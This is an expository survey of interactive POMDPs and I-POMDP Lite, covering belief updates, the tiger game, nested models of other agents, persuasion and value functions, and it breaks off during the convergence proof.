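# Interactive POMDPs and I-POMDP Lite: planning with models of other agents' beliefs and decisions

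## Planning with hidden information when other agents also act

An interactive partially observable Markov decision process, or I-POMDP, is a mathematical model for planning by an agent that cannot see the full state of the world and shares that world with other agents who have their own plans. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011) built it in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* by extending the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model for a single agent acting under uncertainty. A POMDP agent keeps a running estimate of facts it cannot see, such as its own position in a building. An I-POMDP agent also estimates what the other agents believe and want. These estimates take a lot of computation, and much of the research on I-POMDPs has looked for approximations that need less. One, I-POMDP Lite, assumes that the other agents see the true state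 of the world, so the planner need not track their beliefs about it.

### MDPs and POMDPs

In a Markov decision process (MDP), the agent always knows the current state. An MDP is a tuple ⟨S, A, T, R⟩, where S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, T(s, a, s′) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s. The process is called "Markov" because the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent tries to maximize its expected total reward, either over a fixed number of steps (the horizon) or over an infinite future in which a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor below 1.

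A policy is a rule for choosing actions. For an MDP, it can be a table with one action for each state and time step, which dynamic programming fills in from the last step backwards. This is fast, taking about K⁴ operations when K bounds the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026, *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*).

A POMDP takes away the agent's view of the state and supplies observations instead. The tuple grows to ⟨S, A, T, Ω, O, R⟩, where Ω is the set of observations and O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o once action a has led to state s′. One observation may fit several states, so the agent needs a memory. It could store its whole history, but it does not have to. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, explain that a belief, meaning a probability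 distribution b over the states, holds everything in the history that bears on the future. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum predicts the state after the action, the factor O corrects that prediction using the observation, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) reports that an earlier version of its algorithm left out the prediction step, an error that makes the belief wrong whenever the state can change.

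Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a corridor of four squares. The agent can recognise the third square, which is the goal, but the other three look identical. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a wall stops any move off the end. The agent starts by assigning equal probability to squares 1, 2 and 4. If it moves east and does not see the goal, these probabilities become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. If it moves east again and gets the same observation, the probability of square 4 rises to about 0.74.

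With beliefs in hand, the planning problem becomes an MDP whose states are the beliefs. Its optimal value function V satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(b) = maxₐ [ Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | a, b) V(b′) ]

Here b′ is the belief that follows b after action a and observation o. The value of a belief is the expected reward of the best action now, plus the discounted value of the beliefs that action may lead to. Kaelbling and colleagues argue that a correct model yields beliefs that match the true odds, so the expected reward is real and the agent is not rewarded merely for believing it is in a good state. This depends on the model being correct, which is harder to achieve when the model must also cover other agents.

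### The tiger game and the shape of the value function

The usual small example is the tiger game. An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. The reward is 10 for opening the prize door, -100 for opening the tiger's door, and -1 for listening instead. When the agent listens, it hears a growl that seems to come from the correct side with probability 0.85 and from the wrong side otherwise. After the agent opens a door, the game places the tiger behind one of the doors at random and play continues.

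Write p for the probability that the tiger is on the left. Opening the right-hand door earns 10 with probability p and −100 with probability 1 − p, an average of 110p − 100. Listening earns −1 in either case. If only one step remains, opening is the better choice when

110p − 100 > −1, that is, when p > 0.9.

By symmetry, the agent opens the left-hand door when p is below 0.1, and it listens when p is between 0.1 and 0.9. Starting from p = 0.5, one growl from the left raises p to 0.85, which is not enough for the agent to open the right-hand door. A second growl from the left raises p to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97.

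The 0.9 threshold applies only at the last step, when the agent can no longer use what it hears. With two steps left, the agent gains nothing by opening a door immediately, because the tiger then moves and the agent must make its final choice without any information about where it is. Kaelbling and colleagues found that the optimal rule over a long horizon is to listen until the agent has heard two more growls from one side than from the other. When they cut the accuracy of listening to 65%, the required lead rose to five growls. At that accuracy, a lead of four already gives a belief of about 0.92, so an agent with many steps left requires a belief higher than 0.9 before it opens a door.

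In the one-step game, the value of each action is a straight line in p, determined by the action's value if the tiger is on the left and its value if the tiger is on the right. These two numbers, one per state, form an alpha vector. The vectors are (−1, −1) for listening, (10, −100) for opening the right-hand door and (−100, 10) for opening the left-hand door. The agent's best value at any p is the highest of the three lines at that point. It stays at −1 for middle values of p and rises to 10 at both ends.

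The same holds for longer plans. A plan for t steps is a policy tree that specifies a first action and, for every possible observation, a plan for the remaining t − 1 steps. A given tree has expected value α(s) from each state s, so its value at belief b is Σₛ b(s) α(s), which is linear in b. The optimal value function is the maximum of these linear functions over a finite set of trees, so it is piecewise linear and convex. Intuitively, it is convex because an agent that is nearly certain of the state can choose actions that suit that state better than an uncertain agent can. For an infinite horizon, the function stays convex but may need infinitely many pieces. A long enough finite horizon approximates it as closely as desired.

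The difficulty is how quickly the number of trees grows. If the set Γ holds the vectors for t − 1 steps, an exact update can produce |A| · |Γ|^|Ω| vectors for t steps. In the tiger game, the three one-step vectors yield 3 × 3² = 27 candidates for two steps. Only five of those are best at some belief, so the planner can discard the other 22, though identifying them takes more computation. Without pruning, there would be 3 × 27² = 2,187 vectors for three steps.

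Point-based value iteration avoids this growth by planning for only a finite sample of beliefs. Pineau, Gordon and Thrun (2011), in *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs*, collect the sample mostly by simulating forward from the starting belief, and keep only the best alpha vector at each sampled belief. The number of vectors therefore never exceeds the number of samples, and an update takes polynomial time. At a belief outside the sample, the planner uses whichever stored vector scores highest. The method handled problems with around a thousand states, ten times as many as more traditional techniques could. Pineau and colleagues also prove that the error is at most (Rmax − Rmin) δ / (1 − γ)², where Rmax and Rmin are the largest and smallest rewards and δ is the greatest distance from any reachable belief to its nearest sample. This bound is very loose, so the main evidence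 for the method is its performance in experiments. With the tiger problem's rewards, γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 440, although the total discounted reward can never exceed 200.

### Worst-case complexity

POMDPs are hard to solve because of the curse of dimensionality and the curse of history. The curse of dimensionality is that the belief space grows with the number of states, with n states giving a continuous space of n − 1 dimensions. The curse of history is that the number of possible action-observation sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. Point-based methods address the curse of history but are still subject to the curse of dimensionality.

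Over a finite horizon, solving an MDP is P-complete, so it can be done in polynomial time, while solving a POMDP is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and its hardest members very probably have no polynomial-time algorithm. The known exact algorithms for POMDPs take exponential time in the worst case. The infinite-horizon problem with discounting is harder still. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) lists it as undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer every instance. Accepting an approximate solution does not remove the difficulty in general.

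These results apply to the worst case, and many problems have structure that makes planning easier. Dobson and colleagues consider POMDPs in which a guess based on the latest observation alone identifies the true state with at least some fixed probability, whatever that state is. Over a long enough run of observations, at least one such guess is almost certainly right, so the planner can work from recent history and a distribution over when the last correct guess occurred. The running time is then quasipolynomial, slightly worse than polynomial. In practice, planners for large problems mostly simulate possible futures from sampled states. *Belief Embedding Tree Search* (Solinas, Haluška and colleagues, 2026) combines that kind of search with a neural network that learns a compact summary of the belief, and its planner led or was competitive on all six test problems.

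### Adding a second agent

Suppose a second agent in the tiger problem can also listen and open doors. The simplest response is to keep the POMDP and treat the other agent as noise, by averaging its actions into the transition function T. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi try this with a fixed probability of 0.1 that the other agent opens the left door, 0.1 that it opens the right door and 0.8 that it does neither. These figures come from the one-step analysis above, in which an agent opens a door only if its belief is below 0.1 or above 0.9. If every belief the other agent might hold is equally likely, a tenth of them fall in each of those ranges.

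This treatment is exact when all agents see the state and the others follow fixed policies that depend only on it. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) proves that the remaining agent then faces an ordinary MDP, whose optimal policy is a best response. The proof fails if the others change their policies. If their actions depend on private memory, the state must include that memory, and an agent that cannot see it faces a POMDP.

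An agent with its own noisy hearing has such a memory, so treating its actions as noise in the tiger game loses information. Earlier growls become less reliable evidence, because the other agent may have opened a door and moved the tiger since then. After two growls from the same side, the subject agent (the one doing the planning) can be only about 0.95 sure where the tiger is, compared with 0.97 if it knew the other agent had only listened. More seriously, the subject agent cannot learn about the other agent or anticipate changes in its behavior, because the probabilities stay fixed at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. In a three-step version of the game, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi had the subject agent track the other's belief instead. After one round of listening, it gave the other agent a probability of 0.009 of opening the left door, 0.966 of listening and 0.025 of opening the right door, so the noise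 model overstates the chance of an opened door about sixfold.

The general setting for such problems is a partially observable stochastic game. It has a set of agents, a set of states and an initial distribution over the states, and each agent has its own actions, observations and reward function. The transitions, observations and rewards depend on the agents' joint actions, but each agent sees only its own actions and observations. A belief about the state of the world is therefore not enough for planning, because an agent must also predict the other agents' actions, which depend on observations it hasn't seen.

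In a small example from Garrido-Merchán, two rescuers each choose one of two doors, and a victim is behind one of them. Each rescuer gets a private signal that is correct 80% of the time. Both receive 10 if they enter the correct door together, −10 if they enter the wrong door together, and a penalty if they split up.

Game theorists would usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which each agent's policy is a best response to all the others. The rescuers may have several equilibria. If the penalty for splitting up is more than 6, "both always go left" and "both always go right" are both equilibria, because even a rescuer whose signal points the other way loses only 6 on average by staying with its partner. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi object that the concept provides no clear way to choose among equilibria and doesn't specify how to respond to an agent that departs from its equilibrium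 policy.

Because the rescuers share one reward, a planner could instead compute the best joint policy in advance and give each rescuer its part to carry out alone. This planning problem is called a decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP. The approach avoids having to choose among equilibria, but it suits only teams with a common goal and a common planner, and it takes a lot of computation. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) prove in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that the finite-horizon problem is NEXP-complete with as few as two agents. No polynomial-time algorithm for it can therefore exist, and solving it exactly most likely takes doubly exponential time in the worst case.

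An I-POMDP models the problem from the perspective of one agent, the subject agent, which forms a belief about the world and the other agent, predicts the other's actions and chooses its best response. A rescuer with good evidence that its partner always goes left will go left too. The approach needs no shared reward or prior agreement, so it applies to rivals and strangers as well as teammates. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi leave open whether agents who all plan this way would reach an equilibrium, and which one. The quality of the plan depends on the quality of the subject agent's model of the other agent. In the fullest case, this model is a type, which consists of the other agent's belief and its frame, the rest of its decision problem. That belief may be about the subject agent's own beliefs, and so on without end. If the nesting is infinite, the subject agent can in general compute only approximate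 belief updates.

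## How an I-POMDP represents another agent

To predict what a rational agent will do next, one needs to know what it believes and what decision problem it faces. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi collect both in the agent's type. For the other agent, j, the type is

θⱼ = ⟨bⱼ, Aⱼ, Ωⱼ, Tⱼ, Oⱼ, Rⱼ, OCⱼ⟩

where bⱼ is j's belief and the next five elements are the actions, observations, transition function, observation function and rewards of its decision problem. The last element, OCⱼ, is the optimality criterion, the rule by which j adds up rewards over time, including its horizon and any discount factor. The frame, θ̂ⱼ, is everything in the type except the belief, so a type is a pair ⟨bⱼ, θ̂ⱼ⟩.

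### What belongs to the frame and what to the belief

In the tiger game, a second player's frame records that it can listen or open either door, that its hearing is 85% accurate, that the prize is worth 10 and the tiger carries a penalty of 100, and that it plans, for example, only one step ahead. If this player does not model anyone else, its belief is a single number, the probability that the tiger is on the left. The belief changes whenever the player hears a growl, but the frame stays the same throughout the game.

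The subject agent, i, may be unsure about either part. For example, i may know j's frame but not which growls j has heard. After two rounds of listening, j's belief is 0.97, 0.5 or 0.03. Agent j will open a door if both growls came from the same side, and otherwise it will listen again.

Now suppose that i knows j's belief is 0.97 but does not know j's penalty for opening the tiger's door. If the penalty is 100, j opens the right-hand door. If it is 1,000, opening is better than listening only when 1010p − 1000 > −1, which requires a belief above 0.989, so j listens again. An agent that keeps listening may therefore be poorly informed or very cautious, and i needs more evidence to tell which. In their version of the game, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi avoid this problem by assuming that i knows j's frame and is uncertain only about j's belief.

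A type also leaves out details of how j computes, such as its processor speed and memory, which can affect what a real agent does. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi suggest that a "complete" type could include these details, which would make predictions more accurate but the model more complex.

### Intentional and subintentional models

Predicting j's actions from its type requires assuming that j acts rationally on it. An intentional model consists of a type and this assumption. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi apply the assumption strictly, so j chooses only among its optimal actions, each with equal probability.

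Gmytrasiewicz (2020), in *How to Do Things with Words*, also describes a softer rule, softmax, in which the probability of an action a is proportional to exp(λU(a)). U(a) is the action's expected utility, and λ measures how reliably j picks the better option. In the one-step tiger game, a player with belief 0.97 expects 6.7 from opening the right-hand door and −1 from listening. Under the strict rule, the player is certain to open the door. Softmax with λ = 0.1 gives about a 68% chance of opening it and a 32% chance of listening. *Monte Carlo Planning method estimates planning horizons during interactive social exchange* (2015), which applies I-POMDPs to exchanges between people, uses softmax both for the agents' choices and for their predictions of each other.

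In general, a model of agent j is a triple mⱼ = ⟨hⱼ, fⱼ, Oⱼ⟩. The history hⱼ lists what j has observed so far, the computable function fⱼ maps any such history to probabilities for j's actions, and Oⱼ specifies how the environment supplies j's observations. A subintentional model predicts j's actions without attributing beliefs, preferences or rationality to j. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) defines subintentional models as all non-recursive mappings from observation histories to action probabilities. "Non-recursive" means that the prediction never requires modelling what j thinks about another agent.

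The simplest example is the no-information model, which gives every action the same probability (one third each in the tiger game). In fictitious play, i assumes that j draws its actions from a fixed distribution that i does not know. The prior over that distribution is a Dirichlet distribution, which works like a running count of each action. If i starts with a count of one for each of the three actions and then sees j listen seven times, it predicts listening with probability 8/10. Strictly speaking, fictitious play is a family of models, one for each distribution that j might be using.

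Unlike these two models, a finite-state controller makes j's action depend on what j has observed. It has a finite number of nodes, each of which specifies an action or probabilities for several actions, and each observation moves the controller to another node. The best long-run rule for a lone tiger player is to listen until it has heard two more growls from one side than from the other. This rule is a controller with five nodes, which correspond to a lead of two or one on the left, no lead, and a lead of one or two on the right.

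This controller behaves exactly like the rational player whose policy it copies, so i could not tell them apart by watching. But if j's hearing drops to 65% accuracy, an intentional model with the new frame predicts that j will wait for a lead of five growls, whereas the controller still opens a door at two. With a subintentional model, i does not have to solve j's decision problem, but the model's predictions may fail outside the conditions its designer had in mind.

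### The I-POMDP tuple

Let Mⱼ be the set of all models of j that i considers possible, intentional and subintentional. The I-POMDP of agent i is then

I-POMDPᵢ = ⟨ISᵢ, A, Tᵢ, Ωᵢ, Oᵢ, Rᵢ⟩, with ISᵢ = S × Mⱼ.

ISᵢ is the set of interactive states. Each one pairs a physical state with a model of j, for example "the tiger is on the left, and j has the usual frame and a belief of 0.85". With several other agents, an interactive state includes one model of each. A is the set of joint actions, Aᵢ × Aⱼ, and Ωᵢ is the set of i's observations, as in a POMDP. The remaining elements are functions:

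Tᵢ : S × A × S → [0, 1]

Oᵢ : S × A × Ωᵢ → [0, 1]

Rᵢ : ISᵢ × A → ℝ

*Individual Planning in Agent Populations* (2015) adds i's own optimality criterion as a seventh element.

In the two-player tiger game of Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, the tiger moves to a random door if either player opens one, and i hears creaks as well as growls. When both players listen, i hears no creak with probability 0.9. When j opens a door while i listens, i hears a creak from that side with probability 0.9. Agent j's action does not directly affect i's reward.

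Of the three functions, only the reward depends on the full interactive state. An agent can therefore care what another agent believes, for example by wanting a friend to be well informed. In most applications, though, only the physical state affects the reward.

### Two assumptions about autonomy

The transition and observation functions leave out Mⱼ because of two assumptions made by Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi. Under the model non-manipulability assumption, agents' actions do not directly change other agents' models. Without it, i's actions could directly change j's beliefs or rewards, just as an action in an ordinary POMDP may change any part of the state. Under the model non-observability assumption, agents cannot directly observe one another's models, though they can still influence and infer them indirectly.

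Announcements fit the framework, even though people usually make them to change others' beliefs, because j's observation function depends on the joint action. When i speaks, i takes an action, and j observes what it hears and revises its own belief. Seuken and Zilberstein (2005), in *Models and Algorithms for Decentralized Control of Multiple Agents*, prove a similar result for teams. They convert a Dec-POMDP with explicit messages into an ordinary Dec-POMDP by treating sent messages as actions and received messages as observations. They also double the set of states so that the agents alternate between acting and talking.

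Gmytrasiewicz works through an example in which two friendly tiger players hear growls with only 60% accuracy. Both start at 0.5 and listen once, and i hears a growl from the left. Its belief then covers four interactive states:

| | j's belief in "left" is 0.6 | j's belief in "left" is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger on the left | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Tiger on the right | 0.16 | 0.24 |

Next, j sends a sincere message that it puts the probability of "left" at 0.6. This rules out the right-hand column, and i's probability for "left" rises from 0.60 to 0.36/0.52, or about 0.69. If i also hears a second growl from the left, the probability rises to 0.77, the same as after three growls heard alone. The example respects non-observability, because i infers j's belief from the message and what it knows about j's rewards.

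If i suspects that j is not a friend, it must also consider models with a different reward function. In some of these models, j would send the same message after hearing a growl from the right, hoping that i will open the wrong door, so the right-hand column keeps some of its probability. Gmytrasiewicz leaves a full treatment of deception to later work.

Persuasion can be subtler than lying. In the economic theory of Bayesian persuasion, an informed sender commits in advance to a signalling scheme, which gives the probability of each signal in each state of the world. *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy* (2025) points out that the signal is an observation for the receiver and the scheme is its likelihood. The sender can therefore influence the receiver only through what the receiver observes, as non-manipulability requires. Bayes' rule also limits this influence,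 because the receiver's new beliefs, averaged over all the signals, must equal its prior. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) calls this condition Bayes plausibility.

Suppose a sender can see the tiger and wants a one-step player, whose belief that the tiger is on the left is 0.5, to open the right-hand door. The sender commits to signalling "left" whenever the tiger is on the left, and also one ninth of the time when it is on the right. This signal raises the player's belief to 0.9, where opening the door is as good as listening. If the player then opens the door, it does so in 5/9 of games, compared with half if the sender were always honest. In the other 4/9 of games, the player learns that the tiger is on the right, so its average belief is still 5/9 × 0.9 + 4/9 × 0 = 0.5.

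Persuasion that changes what someone wants is harder to represent. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi use non-manipulability to hold j's frame fixed from one step to the next when they derive the belief update. An advertisement that gives j a new taste would change its reward function, and lessons that sharpen its hearing would change its observation function. The model excludes both changes even though they work through what j sees and hears, so non-manipulability is more restrictive than the word "directly" suggests.

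### Moving the exceptions into the physical state

Tampering with a sensor breaks the assumption. If i blocks j's ears with wax, the accuracy of j's hearing, which is part of j's frame, falls from 85% to 50%. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi solve this by including the factor that affects sensing in the physical state. Each state then records where the tiger is and whether j's ears are blocked, which makes four states instead of two. Blocking j's ears now changes the physical state but not the function Oⱼ, which specifies 85% accuracy for clear ears and 50% for blocked ones. Because the wax is part of the physical state, i can also observe that j's ears are blocked without observing j's model.

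The remedy also makes the problem larger because j now has a belief about the condition of its ears, and i must consider whether j has noticed the wax. If j assigns a probability of 0.2 to its ears being blocked, it treats each growl as 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 78% reliable, although the growls actually give it no information.

A modeller could treat some changes of preference in the same way by adding a state variable for whether j has taken a bribe and letting j's rewards depend on it. This works only for influences the modeller has listed in advance, and each yes-or-no variable doubles the number of physical states. It does not cover an intruder who overwrites the stored beliefs of a robot j, because in an I-POMDP j's beliefs can change only through j's own updating. Gmytrasiewicz instead mentions relaxing the assumption itself, so that one agent could change another's frame by disabling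 its sensors or actuators.

The original assumption is enough for many purposes. *Active Deception using Factored Interactive POMDPs to Recognize Cyber Attacker's Intent* (2020) keeps it, even though the paper is about a computer system's defender deceiving attackers. The defender can mislead an attacker by controlling what the attacker observes.

### Types in game theory

The notion of a type comes from John Harsanyi's 1967 work on Bayesian games, in which players lack information about one another, such as what the others stand to gain. A player's type contains all the private information that bears on its decisions. If beliefs are also private, the type must include beliefs about the other players' types, which contain further beliefs, and so on without end. Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir gave these infinite hierarchies a precise mathematical form in 1985. The levels of a hierarchy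 must be coherent. For example, if i's joint belief about the tiger and j's belief implies a probability of 0.7 for "left", then i's belief about the tiger alone must also assign 0.7 to "left".

I-POMDPs borrow this concept of a type but use it differently. A Bayesian game describes all the players from outside, usually with a shared prior over their types, whereas an I-POMDP plans one agent's actions using that agent's own prior over models, which need not match anyone else's. An I-POMDP is also sequential, so j's type changes during the interaction as its belief changes. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also drop the assumption, standard in Bayesian and stochastic games, that agents see one another's actions, so the subject agent has to infer them from evidence such as a creaking door. The Recursive Modeling Method, an earlier formalism by Gmytrasiewicz and Edmund Durfee, already had nested models,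 and I-POMDPs added belief updates and sequential planning.

A computer cannot represent every infinite belief hierarchy. There are uncountably many types but only countably many computable models, so many types have no computable counterpart. A practical planner therefore needs finite hierarchies.

### Building the levels from the bottom

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi define finitely nested I-POMDPs one level at a time. Write Δ(X) for the set of probability distributions over X, Θⱼ for j's types and SMⱼ for its subintentional models. A second subscript gives the level:

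ISᵢ,₀ = S, Θⱼ,₀ = {⟨bⱼ,₀, θ̂ⱼ⟩ : bⱼ,₀ ∈ Δ(S)}, Mⱼ,₀ = Θⱼ,₀ ∪ SMⱼ

ISᵢ,₁ = S × Mⱼ,₀, Θⱼ,₁ = {⟨bⱼ,₁, θ̂ⱼ⟩ : bⱼ,₁ ∈ Δ(ISⱼ,₁)}, Mⱼ,₁ = Θⱼ,₁ ∪ Mⱼ,₀

and in general ISᵢ,ₗ = S × Mⱼ,ₗ₋₁.

A level-0 agent has beliefs about the physical state only and treats other agents' actions as noise, so its decision problem is an ordinary POMDP. A level-1 agent i has beliefs about the physical state and about which level-0 or subintentional model describes the other agent, j. At level 2, i also considers that j may be a level-1 agent with beliefs about i. No agent can model another at its own level or above.

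Papers differ in how they model the other agent. In *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2009) leave out subintentional models and let a level-l agent consider only types at level l−1. *How to Do Things with Words* allows types at every lower level, so agent i can be unsure how sophisticated agent j is. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) drops nested beliefs and predicts j's behavior with a nested MDP, a recursive model of agents who see the true state.

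Each added level makes beliefs harder to write down. In the tiger game, a level-0 belief is one number, such as a 0.7 probability that the tiger is on the left. A level-1 belief has to cover every such number that j might hold, so Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz represent it with density curves over j's belief, one for each combination of physical state and frame. If i knows j's frame, there are two curves, one for each position of the tiger, and the areas under them add up to 1. Two possible frames would require four curves. When i knows j's frame but nothing about the tiger or j's belief, both curves are flat at a height of 0.5. When i knows that j is completely uninformed, each curve is a spike at 0.5. If i has no idea where the tiger is but suspects that j has found out, the curve for "left" is concentrated at high values of j's belief and the curve for "right" at low ones.

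A level-2 belief is a distribution over such sets of curves, and in general no fixed number of parameters can describe it. Even if every curve is a polynomial, its degree can be arbitrarily high, so i might be uncertain about any number of coefficients. Planners therefore usually restrict Mⱼ to a finite set of candidate models and revise the beliefs inside them after every step.

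## Updating beliefs about beliefs and choosing actions

After every step, an I-POMDP agent i must revise its belief over interactive states. This is harder than in a POMDP because the physical state also depends on the action of the other agent, j, which i usually cannot see. Agent j's belief has also changed in response to an observation that i did not see.

### The belief update

Suppose i takes action aᵢ and observes oᵢ. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi derive the new belief from Bayes' rule and the two autonomy assumptions:

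b′ᵢ(s′, θ′ⱼ) = β Σ bᵢ(s, θⱼ) · Pr(aⱼ | θⱼ) · Tᵢ(s, a, s′) · Oⱼ(s′, a, oⱼ) · τ(θⱼ, aⱼ, oⱼ, θ′ⱼ) · Oᵢ(s′, a, oᵢ)

Here a is the joint action (aᵢ, aⱼ), and β makes the probabilities add up to 1. The sum runs over everything i does not know about the last step: the old state s, j's old type θⱼ, j's action aⱼ and j's observation oⱼ. It includes only old types with the same frame as θ′ⱼ, because frames do not change.

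The factors follow the order of events. Agent i starts from its old belief and solves j's decision problem for each type of j it considers possible, which gives Pr(aⱼ | θⱼ), the probability of each of j's actions. The transition function then gives the probability of each physical state that could result from both agents' actions. Next, i works out what j might observe in that state, with probability Oⱼ, and how j would revise its belief. The term τ is 1 if j's update leads exactly to the belief in θ′ⱼ, and 0 otherwise. Together, these factors make up i's prediction, which the final factor, Oᵢ, corrects using what i observed.

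If j is also an I-POMDP agent, computing τ means running j's belief update, which requires predicting i's actions and updating j's model of i, and so on down the levels. The recursion stops at level 0, where j treats i's actions as noise.

The choice of noise affects how confident a level-0 agent becomes. If agent j starts the tiger game at 0.5 and hears two growls from the left, its belief that the tiger is on the left reaches 0.953 under the usual noise, which gives i's three actions probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz mention uniform noise as another option. With each action at one third, j's belief reaches only 0.901, barely enough to open a door on the last turn.

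Because the update applies j's own reasoning, it also tracks j's mistakes. Suppose j believes with probability 0.85 that the tiger is on the left when i opens a door and the tiger moves to a random side. If j then hears a growl from the left, it raises that probability to 0.953, since it thinks the tiger has probably stayed where it was. Agent i knows that the older growl is no longer informative and that the evidence supports only 0.85, but it can still predict what j will do based on j's overconfident belief.

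The formula changes only slightly for a subintentional model. Such a model contains a history instead of a belief, so i appends j's possible observation to the history and reads the action probabilities directly from the model.

Although a frame never changes, i can learn which frame j has. In the previous section, two players both had a belief of 0.97 and planned one step ahead. The one facing a penalty of 100 opened the right-hand door, while the one facing a penalty of 1,000 listened. Suppose i thinks j is equally likely to be either player, then hears no creak. The probability of hearing no creak is 0.05 if j opened the door and 0.9 if j listened. From the silence alone, i's probability that j faces the larger penalty rises from 0.5 to 0.9/0.95, or about 0.95.

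Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz point out that treating interactive states as ordinary states in a standard POMDP solver would require a transition function that includes j's belief updates, so one would have to solve j's decision problems before writing the function down. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) describes the same kind of nesting with an everyday example. Zoe meets Ali at a bar, infers where he probably works, and uses this to guess which bar he will choose the next day. No single Bayesian network can represent this model, because Zoe's choice depends on an inference she makes inside it.

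### Two rounds of listening in the tiger game

In Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's example, agent i doesn't know where the tiger is and knows that agent j doesn't either, so both assign a probability of 0.5 to each location. Agent i listens. It solves j's decision problem and finds that j will certainly listen too, so the tiger stays where it is.

Agent j will hear a growl from one side or the other and move to 0.85 or 0.15. If the tiger is on the left, j hears it there with probability 0.85, so the interactive state "tiger on the left, j at 0.85" gets a predicted probability of 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425. Agent i then hears a growl from the left and no creak. With both players listening, this observation has probability 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.765 if the tiger is on the left and 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.135 if it is on the right. Multiplying and rescaling gives the new belief:

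| Interactive state | Predicted | Probability of i's observation | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger left, j at 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.765 | 0.7225 |
| Tiger left, j at 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.765 | 0.1275 |
| Tiger right, j at 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.135 | 0.0225 |
| Tiger right, j at 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.135 | 0.1275 |

Agent i now gives "left" a probability of 0.85, just as a lone player would. The silence made no difference, because i was already certain that j would listen. Agent i's probability that j also gives "left" a probability of 0.85 has risen from 0.5 to 0.745, even though i has not observed j. Both players hear the same tiger, so a growl from the left makes it more likely that j heard one from the left too.

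Agent i therefore needs a joint belief over the tiger's location and j's belief, rather than a separate estimate of each. Multiplying the separate probabilities, 0.85 that the tiger is on the left and 0.745 that j assigns 0.85 to the left, gives 0.63 for both being true, but the correct probability is 0.7225.

Now suppose that both players listen again and i makes the same observation. To keep the numbers simple, let j ignore the chance that i opens a door, so that j's belief moves to 0.97, 0.5 or 0.03. The same calculation gives:

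| | j at 0.97 | j at 0.5 | j at 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger left | 0.701 | 0.247 | 0.022 |
| Tiger right | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.022 |

Agent i now assigns a probability of about 0.97 to "left." It also assigns about 0.70 to j being confident enough to open the right-hand door, 0.26 to j's belief being back at 0.5, and 0.04 to j being confident enough to open the left-hand door.

These predictions can reverse i's decision. Suppose i has two turns left and j plans only one step ahead, so that j opens a door as soon as its belief passes 0.9. Then j has about a 0.745 probability of opening a door on this turn, which would move the tiger. If i listens once more, its belief will fall from 0.97 to 0.62 before it hears the next growl. Opening the right-hand door immediately and listening on the last turn is worth 5.7 on average, while listening first is worth about −0.1. A lone player with the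 same belief should listen first (6.6 against 5.7), because the tiger will stay put. A player who treats j as noise also opens the door at once, but it overestimates the value of listening first, at about 4.3, because it gives j only a 0.2 probability of opening a door.

### The value function and what carries over from POMDPs

To choose an action, i needs the value of each belief. The value function has the same form as the Bellman equation for a POMDP, with the reward averaged over j's possible actions:

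U(bᵢ) = max over aᵢ of [ Σ bᵢ(is) ERᵢ(is, aᵢ) + γ Σ Pr(oᵢ | aᵢ, bᵢ) U(b′ᵢ) ]

ERᵢ(is, aᵢ) = Σ Rᵢ(is, aᵢ, aⱼ) Pr(aⱼ | mⱼ)

In the upper line, the first sum runs over interactive states and the second over i's observations. In the lower line, the sum runs over j's actions, and mⱼ is the model of j in the interactive state *is*. Agent j therefore affects the value in two ways, by changing i's immediate reward and by changing the beliefs that i may hold next. In this version of the tiger game, j has only the second effect.

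Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi prove that three useful properties of POMDPs carry over to I-POMDPs. The first is sufficiency, which means that i's current belief contains everything in its past observations that bears on the future. In a POMDP, a belief about the physical state is enough, as Garrido-Merchán explains, because the agent's own history is the only information in the system that bears on the hidden state. With a second agent, j's history matters too, and the interactive state accounts for this by including j's belief. Sufficiency holds because the update computes i's new belief using only its old belief, last action and last observation.

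The convergence result concerns value iteration, which starts from any bounded guess at the value function and repeatedly applies the equation above to improve it. Write H for one such step, called a backup. If U and V are two guesses, then

‖HU − HV‖ ≤ γ ‖U − V‖

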